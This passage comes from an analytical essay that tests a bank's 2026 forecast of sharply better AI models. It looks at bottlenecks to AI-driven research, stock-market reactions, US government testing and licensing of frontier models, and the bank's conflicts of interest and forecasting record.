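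The supply of chips for experiments could keep $a$ small. Under Cotra's assumption, a hundredfold increase in research labor makes software progress only ten times as fast if experimental compute stays the same. If researchers already had more good ideas than chips to test them, the gain would be smaller still. Anthropic's essay also lists chip production and the electricity grid among the possible limits, though the company did not think a stall was likely. Lorica (2026) says in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check this finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

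Human judgment is the other likely limit. Anthropic argues that great new ideas are rare in AI, that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude does this well. It also thinks research taste may be another skill that models lack at first and later learn. The score on its own next-step test rose from 51% to 64% in five months, which supports this a little. But the test covers small decisions within a session. Choosing a research programme for a year is harder, and there are far fewer examples to learn from. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

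Evans objects more generally that, besides lacking a theory of scaling, researchers have no good theory of what intelligence is, so they cannot calculate when a given rate of improvement would reach it. This is a fair criticism of anyone who names a month, including Ba, but it is no reason to expect a later date rather than an earlier one.

### What would settle Ba's claim

If Ba meant only that AI would contribute substantially to building better AI, Anthropic had probably met his forecast by October 2026. If he meant that AI would build its successor without people, no laboratory is known to have achieved this by December 2026, and most of the dates above fall after his deadline.

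The clearest test would be a new model for which an AI system had chosen the experiments, interpreted them and designed the training run, while people only set the budget and checked safety. It would also have to beat its predecessor by at least the usual margin. An outside evaluator would need access to the laboratory's records to confirm who made the decisions. If METR repeated its assessment in spring 2027 and still found that AI could not make major contributions to training without human help, the stronger claim would have failed, however much of the code AI was writing by then.

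## Whether investors and governments were prepared

Morgan Stanley's quoted warning was about the market, while Altman's was about the world. Investors are prepared for a change when share prices already reflect it. To be prepared, governments need the legal power to act on a dangerous model and enough technical knowledge to recognize one.

### What investors had priced in by March

Investors had begun selling shares in companies that AI might harm well before the March note. According to Deep News, Morgan Stanley estimated in February how much of the MSCI Europe index of larger European companies investors saw as exposed to disruption by AI. The proportion rose from about 4% in mid-January to 7% in early February and 24% on February 13. Banks accounted for most of the last increase, and without them the figure was about 10%. Investors had only recently begun to worry about banks, mainly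 because AI might push down prices and employment across the economy. The percentages are the analysts' interpretation of investors' opinions, so they are weaker evidence than share prices.

Share valuations had also fallen. A price-to-earnings ratio is a company's share price divided by its annual earnings per share, and it falls when investors expect less of the company's future. Among European companies whose exposure to AI disruption investors were still debating, the ratio had fallen from 24 at the start of 2025 to 16.4. Among those that investors agreed AI would disrupt, it had fallen from 24.7 to 11.1. If earnings were unchanged, share prices fell by 32% and 55%. The analysts warned that shares in the first group could fall as those in the second had. Falling to the same ratio would have cut their price by about another third.

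Byrd and colleagues also thought that investors had overreacted in places. On February 11, they called the selling "broad and largely indiscriminate" and listed 46 shares, including Spotify, that they considered unfairly sold. Their price targets for these shares were a median of 62% above the market price. *Markets in Focus* (2026), from the index company MSCI, reported that investors in the United States had marked down the software industry as a whole, with little distinction between companies, even though analysts' short-term earnings forecasts for it rose during February. Shing, Kemper and Gérard (2026) of BNP Paribas described a "sell first, ask questions later" environment in *Equity Focus*.

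A fictional essay then made the selling worse. On Sunday, February 22, the investment newsletter Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written as if from two years in the future. In its scenario, AI agents replace white-collar workers so quickly that US unemployment passes 10% and share prices fall 38% (Fortune, February 24, 2026). Companies produce more, but laid-off workers stop spending, which leads to further cuts and eventually to trouble in the $13 trillion mortgage market. The essay calls the output that no longer reaches households "ghost GDP".

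The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell more than 800 points the next day, and only 27% of stocks rose. DePorre (2026), a market columnist, named the essay as the main reason, while noting its clear disclaimer that it was not a prediction. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) was more careful, calling this perhaps the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". The trading firm Citadel Securities soon published a rebuttal, arguing that the essay ignored basic macroeconomics, according to Lichtenberg's *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026).

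If the March note meant that investors had not noticed AI's progress, these events contradict it. The bank's own analysts wrote that they were "continually surprised at how quickly, and violently" their prediction about falling prices had come to drive share prices, as Lichtenberg reported from the conference. But investors who sell a whole industry because of a hypothetical scenario are acting out of fear rather than carefully estimating what a better model would do to each company's profits. The note is easier to defend if it meant that investors knew roughly what was coming but had misjudged its size, its timing or the companies it would hurt, though that claim is also much harder to refute because almost any later price movement would fit it.

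### Share prices from April to December

Shares of AI's suppliers rose enormously until June and then fell. The table shows the closing level of the PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 chip companies, on selected dates. Most of the figures come from Ehsan's *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026), and the November 20 figure comes from EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026).

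| Date | Index | Change since the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 7,083 | |
| June 22, 2026 (record) | 14,635 | +107% |
| End of September | 12,629 | +78% |
| October 30 | 10,689 | +51% |
| November 20 | 8,409 | +19% |
| November 30 | 9,439 | +33% |

The record came 13 days after Anthropic released Fable 5. The index lost about 12% in the first two days of July and finished the month down 20.6%. *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days* (Constantin, 2026) reports that investors were moving money from chip makers to software companies. The Dow reached a record in the same week.

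On July 30, in the podcast episode *Blind Spots in the AI Infrastructure Selloff*, Byrd (2026) gave the bank's explanation for the selloff. Byrd attributed it to profit-taking, crowded positions and forced selling, with no weakening in the underlying business. Positions are crowded when many funds own the same shares, often bought with borrowed money. When the price drops, lenders demand repayment, the funds have to sell, and the price drops further. Byrd thought investors were exaggerating three concerns: that companies would not pay much for AI, that efficient Chinese models would reduce demand for chips, and that data centers would run short of power. On the first concern, Byrd estimated that a task costing $2 to $5 in computing could save a company $55. The saving was unchanged from April, but the computing cost was several times what Byrd's April figures had implied.

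Nvidia's sales support the claim that business was strong. Its revenue in the quarter to October 25 was $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier, and the company expected about $130 billion in the next quarter. But Byrd gave no figures for fund positions or forced sales in the episode, so the rest of the explanation is hard to check.

It also fits the autumn less well. The index recovered part of its July loss by September, as one would expect after forced selling, but then fell by more than 10% in both October and November, its first such run since 2008. It dropped 12.25% on November 5 alone (International Business Times, *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout*, 2026). After another fall of 10.7% on November 20, Troise and Veiga (*Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*, 2026) listed several causes: investors doubted that spending on AI could keep growing,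 opponents of new data centers had won in the midterm elections, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had left after a scandal. The swings continued into December, when the index fell 6.4% in a day, just after passing 10,000 (Ehsan, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*, 2026).

Software shares did the reverse. They were hit hardest in the winter but recovered in the second half of the year, and by late November the software companies in the S&P 500 were doing better than the chip companies. هيربرت (2026), in *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي*, a Financial Times article in Arabic translation, explains that investors had come to see software companies' customers and private data as protection. Investors also stopped treating the industry as a single block. The security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were up 72% and 89% for the year, while Salesforce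 and Adobe were down more than 30% and the accounting-software company Intuit was down 58%.

Software shares as a group rose after the spring models were released, which does not fit the bank's forecast well. If investors had underestimated the harm those models would do to software companies, the shares should have fallen further. The chip makers' rise to the June record is better evidence that the market was unprepared, because it suggests that investors had underestimated the demand for computing power. But those shares later lost more than a third of their value, so investors may simply have overestimated demand in June.

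### Why price moves are weak evidence of surprise

Even perfectly informed investors cannot set a price that never moves. Suppose a software company's shares are worth $100 if AI models improve gradually and $60 if they make a sudden jump. If investors think a jump has probability $p$, the price beforehand is roughly

$$100(1-p) + 60p = 100 - 40p.$$

| Investors' estimate of the chance of a jump | Price before | Fall when the jump comes |
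|---|---|---|
| 10% | $96 | 38% |
| 50% | $80 | 25% |
| 90% | $64 | 6% |

In the middle row, the shares lose a quarter of their value even though investors had seen a 50% chance of a jump. A large fall therefore shows that the outcome was uncertain beforehand, not that nobody had foreseen it. A small fall is also ambiguous, because investors might have expected the jump or might not yet have understood it.

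Prices also respond to many events at once, which makes it hard to attribute a move to any one of them. The chip index began a two-day fall on July 1, the day Fable 5 returned to the public, but investors were also reacting that week to a weak jobs report, which changed their expectations for interest rates. In November they had an election, the Huang scandal, a war with Iran and Anthropic's stock-market debut to consider.

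Investors can also judge a technology correctly but misjudge who will profit from it. The Financial Times quoted one strategist who said that investors did not know who AI's winners and losers would be, and who called 2026 a guessing game. A fairer test of the bank's claim would compare analysts' profit forecasts for exposed companies just before and after each model's release, using similar but less exposed companies as a control. Option prices would also help because they show how large a price move investors were paying to insure against.

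### How the US government responded

The US government had no settled procedure when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on advanced models on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and technology executives. He said he objected to "certain aspects" of the order. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that the version Trump signed on June 2 was narrower and did not require licences or permits.

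The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), they were then to design a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before wider release. OpenAI said within days that it would take part (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*).

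The administration intervened twice before the deadline for the test that was supposed to identify dangerous models. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, a week into the 60 days. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw both models, which did not return until July 1, the legal publication Lawfare reports in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5. On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organizations that the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

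The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. It was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in November The Information reported that officials were refusing to release information about it. Keeping the test itself secret makes sense, because developers could train their models to pass a published test and attackers could learn from it, but there is much less reason to hide the rules on who decides, by when, and how a company can object. On October 4, almost six months after Mythos Preview, Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported.

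Outside analysts with very different politics reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that a nominally voluntary programme had become an involuntary system of approval before release. The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework "voluntary" in name only. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe model but called what had emerged "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* described the framework as a continuation of the administration's habit of governing by executive discretion rather than ordinary rules.

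These judgments are mostly about how the government used its power, and less about whether officials understood the models. The government's power was clear, since it had a leading model offline within three days of its release. Officials also had some knowledge of the models, as the American and British tests of Kimi K3's hacking ability showed. But in June the United States lacked an agreed way to turn a test result into a decision, and outsiders still cannot tell whether the secret framework provides one.

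Germany was at an earlier stage. Its National Security Council decided to create an AI security institute, with a core made up of the federal cybersecurity office and the agency that regulates networks such as telecoms and energy. According to LawAI, a legal research organization, the decision seems mainly to concern how advanced models affect cybersecurity, but a state secretary has since indicated that the institute will cover more. The institute's remit was therefore still unsettled when the models it was meant to assess already existed.

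### Whether slow adoption buys time

Many people who study how technologies spread would consider this alarm about readiness overdone. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that a model affects the economy only when people use it, and that organizations take years to change their software, contracts, training and legal responsibilities. During those years, schools, courts and regulators can adapt in response to real problems rather than hypothetical ones.

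There is good evidence for the premise. MSCI cites March research by Anthropic in which automated use covered only about a third of the feasible tasks even in the most exposed occupations, and unemployment in those occupations had not risen since late 2022. Companies' limited use of AI later in the year also supports it. The software industry is an example of adaptation. Investors panicked in February, and by autumn they had worked out that some companies were far more exposed than others. The argument is weaker for people who feel the effects early, such as graduates looking for a first job in an exposed occupation, because averages for the whole economy hide those effects.

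Slow adoption gives the least protection against risks that do not depend on broad adoption. A hospital that wants to use a new model must buy it, test it, train its staff and get legal approval, while a criminal who wants to attack the hospital needs only access to the model. The danger therefore depends on the most reckless capable user, and the typical user's slowness does not reduce it. Slowness can even increase the danger, because the hospital may take months to install patches for flaws that a better model has found. This concern was behind the June executive order. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes months of debate within the administration about models that could dramatically accelerate cyberattacks.

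Defenders can use the same models, and if they get them first, they can repair flaws before attackers find them. This happened to some extent in 2026, when Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and reports of software flaws then spiked. The nine weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5 were useful to defenders, but they resulted from one company's decision, not from slow adoption.

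Such a head start lasts only until someone else releases an equally capable model. In early 2026, open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are public, were about four months behind the best closed ones, though probably further behind in hacking. A government that gets 30 days' early access to an American model can therefore expect at least a few months to strengthen its defences, provided its agencies know what to test for on the first day.

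## The bank's interests and forecasting record

Morgan Stanley stood to gain if its clients believed that much better AI models were coming. This interest does not make the forecast wrong, but it matters for claims that clients had to take on trust, such as the ten-for-two rule.

### How the bank profits from AI

Fund managers pay for research partly through commissions on their trades. A warning that the market is unprepared encourages them to trade, and the bank earns a commission whether they buy or sell. The bank therefore profits from surprising forecasts, whether they are hopeful or gloomy.

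Optimistic AI forecasts help a bank's financing business, because investors are more willing to fund data centers if they expect AI to keep improving for as long as the loans last. The bank earns interest on its own loans to data-center builders, and fees when it arranges other lenders' loans or sells bonds to investors. *Bridging a $1.5tr Data Center Financing Gap* (Patkar, Tyler and colleagues, 2025), a Morgan Stanley report to which Byrd contributed, estimated that companies would spend $2.9 trillion on data centers worldwide from 2025 through 2028. The largest cloud companies could pay for $1.4 trillion of that from their own cash flow, leaving $1.5 trillion to be financed by outsiders. If banks earned half a percent on that amount, they would share $7.5 billion.

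The best-documented income comes from share offerings. Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs led Anthropic's initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public, in November 2026. Each bank underwrote 20.5% of the $81.3 billion offering, committing to buy those shares and resell them, and earned $113 million, according to *Anthropic’s IPO nets Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley $113 million apiece* (Chittum, 2026). Each had also earned roughly $100 million from SpaceX's offering in June. SpaceX owns SpaceXAI, so Morgan Stanley earned more than $200 million in about five months from companies that run two of the five leading American AI laboratories.

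PYMNTS's *Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs Land Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic had picked its lead banks by June 3, less than three months after the March note. Banks compete for such work long before they win it, so the incentive probably existed in March. But there is no public evidence that the forecast helped Morgan Stanley win the work, and Goldman Sachs earned the same fee without making that forecast.

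### The separation of research from banking

During the dot-com boom, analysts at several large banks published flattering research to win banking clients. In 2003, twelve banks, including Morgan Stanley, accepted the Global Research Analyst Settlement, which made them separate research from investment banking. One rule required a chaperone whenever analysts and investment bankers communicated.

The settlement ended three months before the March note. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) agreed on December 5, 2025, to end the remaining requirements, according to the SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). A judge approved Morgan Stanley's request on December 16, according to NYU's database of enforcement cases.

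*2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports*, a rule still in force from FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, bars investment bankers from approving research before publication, supervising analysts or influencing their pay. Analysts may not help pitch for banking business, and a bank may not promise favorable research to win it. After underwriting a company's first share offering, a bank must normally wait at least ten days before publishing research on the company. For Anthropic, that wait lasted until about the end of November.

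Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, argued that the settlement was still necessary. Cook, who runs FINRA, disagreed in *Time to Move On* and pointed out that the rule covers more than 250 firms that the settlement never did. In one case from 2014, analysts at several settlement banks and at least one other firm improperly sought work on the same share offering, and FINRA punished them under its rules. Cook is right that the settlement had not prevented this, but FINRA's rules had not prevented it either.

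The rule may also become looser. In October 2026, FINRA listed "streamlining" its research rules among its priorities, though it was still gathering opinions. SIFMA, the industry's trade association, wants to replace some specific disclosures with a standard statement that a bank may do business with the companies it covers (*Form Meets Function*).

A forecast about technology can fall partly outside FINRA's current rule on disclosing conflicts. The rule's definition of a research report excludes documents that only comment on market conditions or recommend holding more or less of an industry. An analyst speaking in public must disclose conflicts only when recommending or giving an opinion on a particular company's shares. Byrd could therefore predict better LLMs on a podcast without having to say which developers were the bank's clients.

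### What the disclosures show

Morgan Stanley's research reports warn on the first page of a possible conflict of interest that "could affect the objectivity of Morgan Stanley Research". The back pages break down the bank's ratings by whether a company has paid it for investment banking in the past 12 months. The table uses the June 30, 2025 figures from Patkar and colleagues' report. "Overweight" means the analyst expects a share to do better than the average of those their team covers, and "underweight" means worse.

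| Rating | 831 banking clients | 2,895 other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Overweight | 45% | 39% |
| Equal-weight | 46% | 43% |
| Underweight | 10% | 18% |

Clients were about half as likely as other companies to have a negative rating. Biased analysts would produce this pattern, but so would other causes. Companies that are doing well raise more money and deserve better ratings, and a company with a poor rating may take its business to another bank.

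According to the same pages, the pay of the bank's bond analysts is not linked to banking transactions but depends partly on "firm profitability or revenues". A large fee can therefore slightly benefit analysts who had nothing to do with the deal.

### From forecast to recommendation

Byrd connected the forecast to investments from the start. On March 6, in Morgan Stanley's *AI's $3 Trillion Question* (2026), he listed assets, including metals, infrastructure, luxury goods and computing power, that should gain value as AI makes other things cheaper. In the same discussion, he said that intelligence would become the new "coin of the realm", a phrase Fortune quoted a week later, and continued, "I would want to own the purveyors of intelligence."

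When AI shares fell in July, the bank saw a chance to buy, as the title of its article *Buying the AI Infrastructure Dip* suggests. That advice had not worked by the end of November, at least for chip companies as a group. The PHLX Semiconductor Index's movements imply that an investor who bought it at the end of July was down between 6% and 19% four months later. The bank's price targets are normally for 12 to 18 months ahead, so it is too early to call the advice wrong.

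By October, Morgan Stanley considered Nvidia the best balance of risk and reward in the sector. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Morgan Stanley’s favorite AI stock is 92% exposed*, the bank's analysts calculated that 91.7% of Nvidia's 2027 revenue would depend on demand for AI infrastructure, the highest share of any company on their list. In their model, Amazon's cloud business and SpaceX together provided about 54% of Nvidia's 2027 revenue from the largest cloud companies. The recommendation therefore relied heavily on spending by SpaceX, whose shares the bank had helped to sell four months earlier.

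### Studies of analysts' bias and accuracy

*Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Larocque, 2017) describes how Larocque and two co-authors studied stock recommendations from 1998 to 2009. They compared each recommendation with the median recommendation from all analysts covering the same company, then checked whether analysts were more favorable when their bank had sold the company's shares or bonds or advised it on a merger.

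After the 2003 settlement, the bias fell by as much as 81% at the twelve banks that settled, and it had disappeared by the end of the period. It remained strong at other banks, and Larocque concludes that the industry-wide rules introduced at the same time were largely ineffective at the large banks among them.

Morgan Stanley was one of the banks where the bias faded. Much of the later improvement came from new analysts who showed no bias, which suggests a change in hiring or culture that could outlast a court order. But the settlement seems to have been what reduced the bias, and it is no longer in force. FINRA's current rule, from 2015, is stricter than the ones in the study, so nobody yet knows how well it works without the settlement.

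Other results are less clear. *Was the Global Settlement Effective in Mitigating Systematic Bias* (2017) examined analysts whose banks were advising on mergers. Their optimism fell more in the United States than abroad over the 180 days around an announcement, but the evidence for the 90 days before it was mixed. NTU's *Talking Down the Competition* reports that analysts are too pessimistic about the competitors of their banks' clients, though this bias is 84.5% smaller at more reputable banks.

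Analysts can be biased without being dishonest. Malmendier and Shanthikumar ask whether analysts deliberately inflate recommendations to please banking clients or sincerely expect too much of the companies they follow. Separating analysts from bankers does not correct sincere overconfidence, which is a real possibility for a team that has spent years studying AI. *Experts' earning forecasts* found that analysts' profit forecasts for large US companies were too high on average. The error nearly vanished in 1993–95, grew again during the internet bubble and shrank after it, so excitement about a new technology may affect forecasts even when banks' incentives stay much the same.

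Analysts have some skill at predicting earnings. *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI* (2024) found that they correctly predicted whether earnings would rise or fall 71.1% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT was right about half the time. But *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2026) found that analysts' performance in predicting earnings was largely consistent with a random benchmark. The two findings are compatible if analysts as a group know something useful but luck explains most of the differences in their accuracy. In that case, an analyst's good record on earnings is weak evidence that the next forecast will be right.

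These studies apply only partly to Byrd's forecast. Researchers can measure bias in stock ratings because many analysts rate the same company, and they can score earnings forecasts because companies report earnings every quarter. Byrd, by contrast, made a single prediction about a quantity with no agreed unit. What would count as optimism is also unclear, because much better models would help chip makers and could hurt software companies, and a large bank wants business from both. The research gives clients a reason to be suspicious of the forecast, but they can't use it to calculate how far to discount it.

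### Disagreement inside the bank

Morgan Stanley made the forecast publicly and with dates, so it risked embarrassment if the forecast failed. The bank also published a more cautious view in its outlook for 2026, released in November 2025. The main risk it named was that AI investment would fail to raise productivity while companies took on more debt. However, Deep News' *Key 2026 Risk is "AI Capital Boom Fails to Boost Productivity"* (2025) also reports that the bank considered this unlikely in 2026, so the warning was a caveat in an optimistic outlook.

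Lisa Shalett, chief investment officer of the bank's wealth-management business, was more cautious. In February 2026, her team wrote that AI was turning the big technology companies into "capital-intensive, cash-flow-hungry businesses" and that investors would probably stop paying ever-higher multiples of their earnings, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Morgan Stanley hails rare ‘reindustrialization renaissance’ of AI economy*. Josh Baer, the bank's software analyst, appeared onstage with Byrd on March 5 and described AI "more as an evolution for software than a revolution".

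Such disagreement suggests that the bank did not require its staff to take the same view. It also means that the bank can usually point to someone who was right. These colleagues' doubts about how much AI would earn or disrupt are compatible with Byrd's prediction that the models would improve sharply by June.

### Testing a forecast with base rates

Michael Mauboussin, who works in the bank's investment-management business, published the most useful method for checking such claims. Mauboussin and Callahan (2026), in *Bayes and Base Rates*, recommend starting from a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases, and then adjusting it as evidence arrives. One of their examples is OpenAI's projection that its revenue would grow from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029. That requires annual growth of

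$$\left(\frac{145}{3.7}\right)^{1/5} - 1 \approx 108\%.$$

Across 18,897 five-year periods for US public companies that started with sales of $2 billion to $5 billion, average growth was 7.0% a year, with a standard deviation of 10.6 percentage points. OpenAI's target is about 9.5 standard deviations above that average, and no company in the sample had grown that fast.

A starting probability of zero would make any later evidence useless, so forecasters use a small positive number instead. One common formula gives

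$$\frac{1}{18{,}897 + 2} \approx 0.005\%.$$

If OpenAI's early growth is 100 times as likely in a company that will reach such a target as in one that will not, the probability rises to about 0.5%. But the 18,897 periods come from only 2,229 companies. Counting each company once gives a starting probability of 0.045%, which the same evidence raises to about 4%.

The result also depends on which past cases count as similar. Mauboussin and Callahan acknowledge that base rates can change, and Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. In an October report, the bank's analysts used history to argue the opposite case. They found that Wall Street had underestimated four earlier computing cycles (PCs, the internet, mobile and cloud) by an average of 38%, according to Lichtenberg. All four technologies succeeded, so the comparison leaves out cases in which investors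 expected too much.

Byrd could have used the same method in March by counting how often new models had clearly beaten the trend within a three-month period. He offered no such count in public.

### Earlier forecasts of AI spending

The bank's earlier AI forecasts that can be checked are mostly about money. The table compares Patkar and colleagues' July 2025 forecasts with the figures in the October 2026 report, as Lichtenberg gives them.

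| | July 2025 forecast | October 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in 2026 | $664 billion | About $980 billion |
| Spending in 2027 | $813 billion | $1.58 trillion (new forecast) |
| Spending in 2028 | $920 billion | $1.8 trillion (new forecast) |
| Bonds sold by large technology companies | $200 billion of additional bonds through 2028 | About $255 billion in 2026 by mid-October |

The July figures cover data centers worldwide, while the October figures cover spending by large cloud companies and AI cloud providers, including $195 billion of leases in 2027. Part of the increase also comes from higher prices for components such as memory. Even so, the bank clearly underestimated the boom, since its new forecast for 2027 is about 70% above the old one without the leases.

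An analyst who wanted only to promote AI would probably have forecast more spending. The underestimate of bond sales is less reassuring, because a low figure suited anyone selling bonds. Patkar and colleagues argued that investors would not demand much higher interest rates, partly because the amount of new debt was "manageable". Companies then sold more than the whole four-year estimate in less than ten months. The report did warn that its projections involved "some guesswork" and that bond sales could exceed them.

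The bank's forecasters underestimated investment in 2025, but that does not show that they can predict what the spending will produce. Byrd could still have expected too much from the models in 2026.
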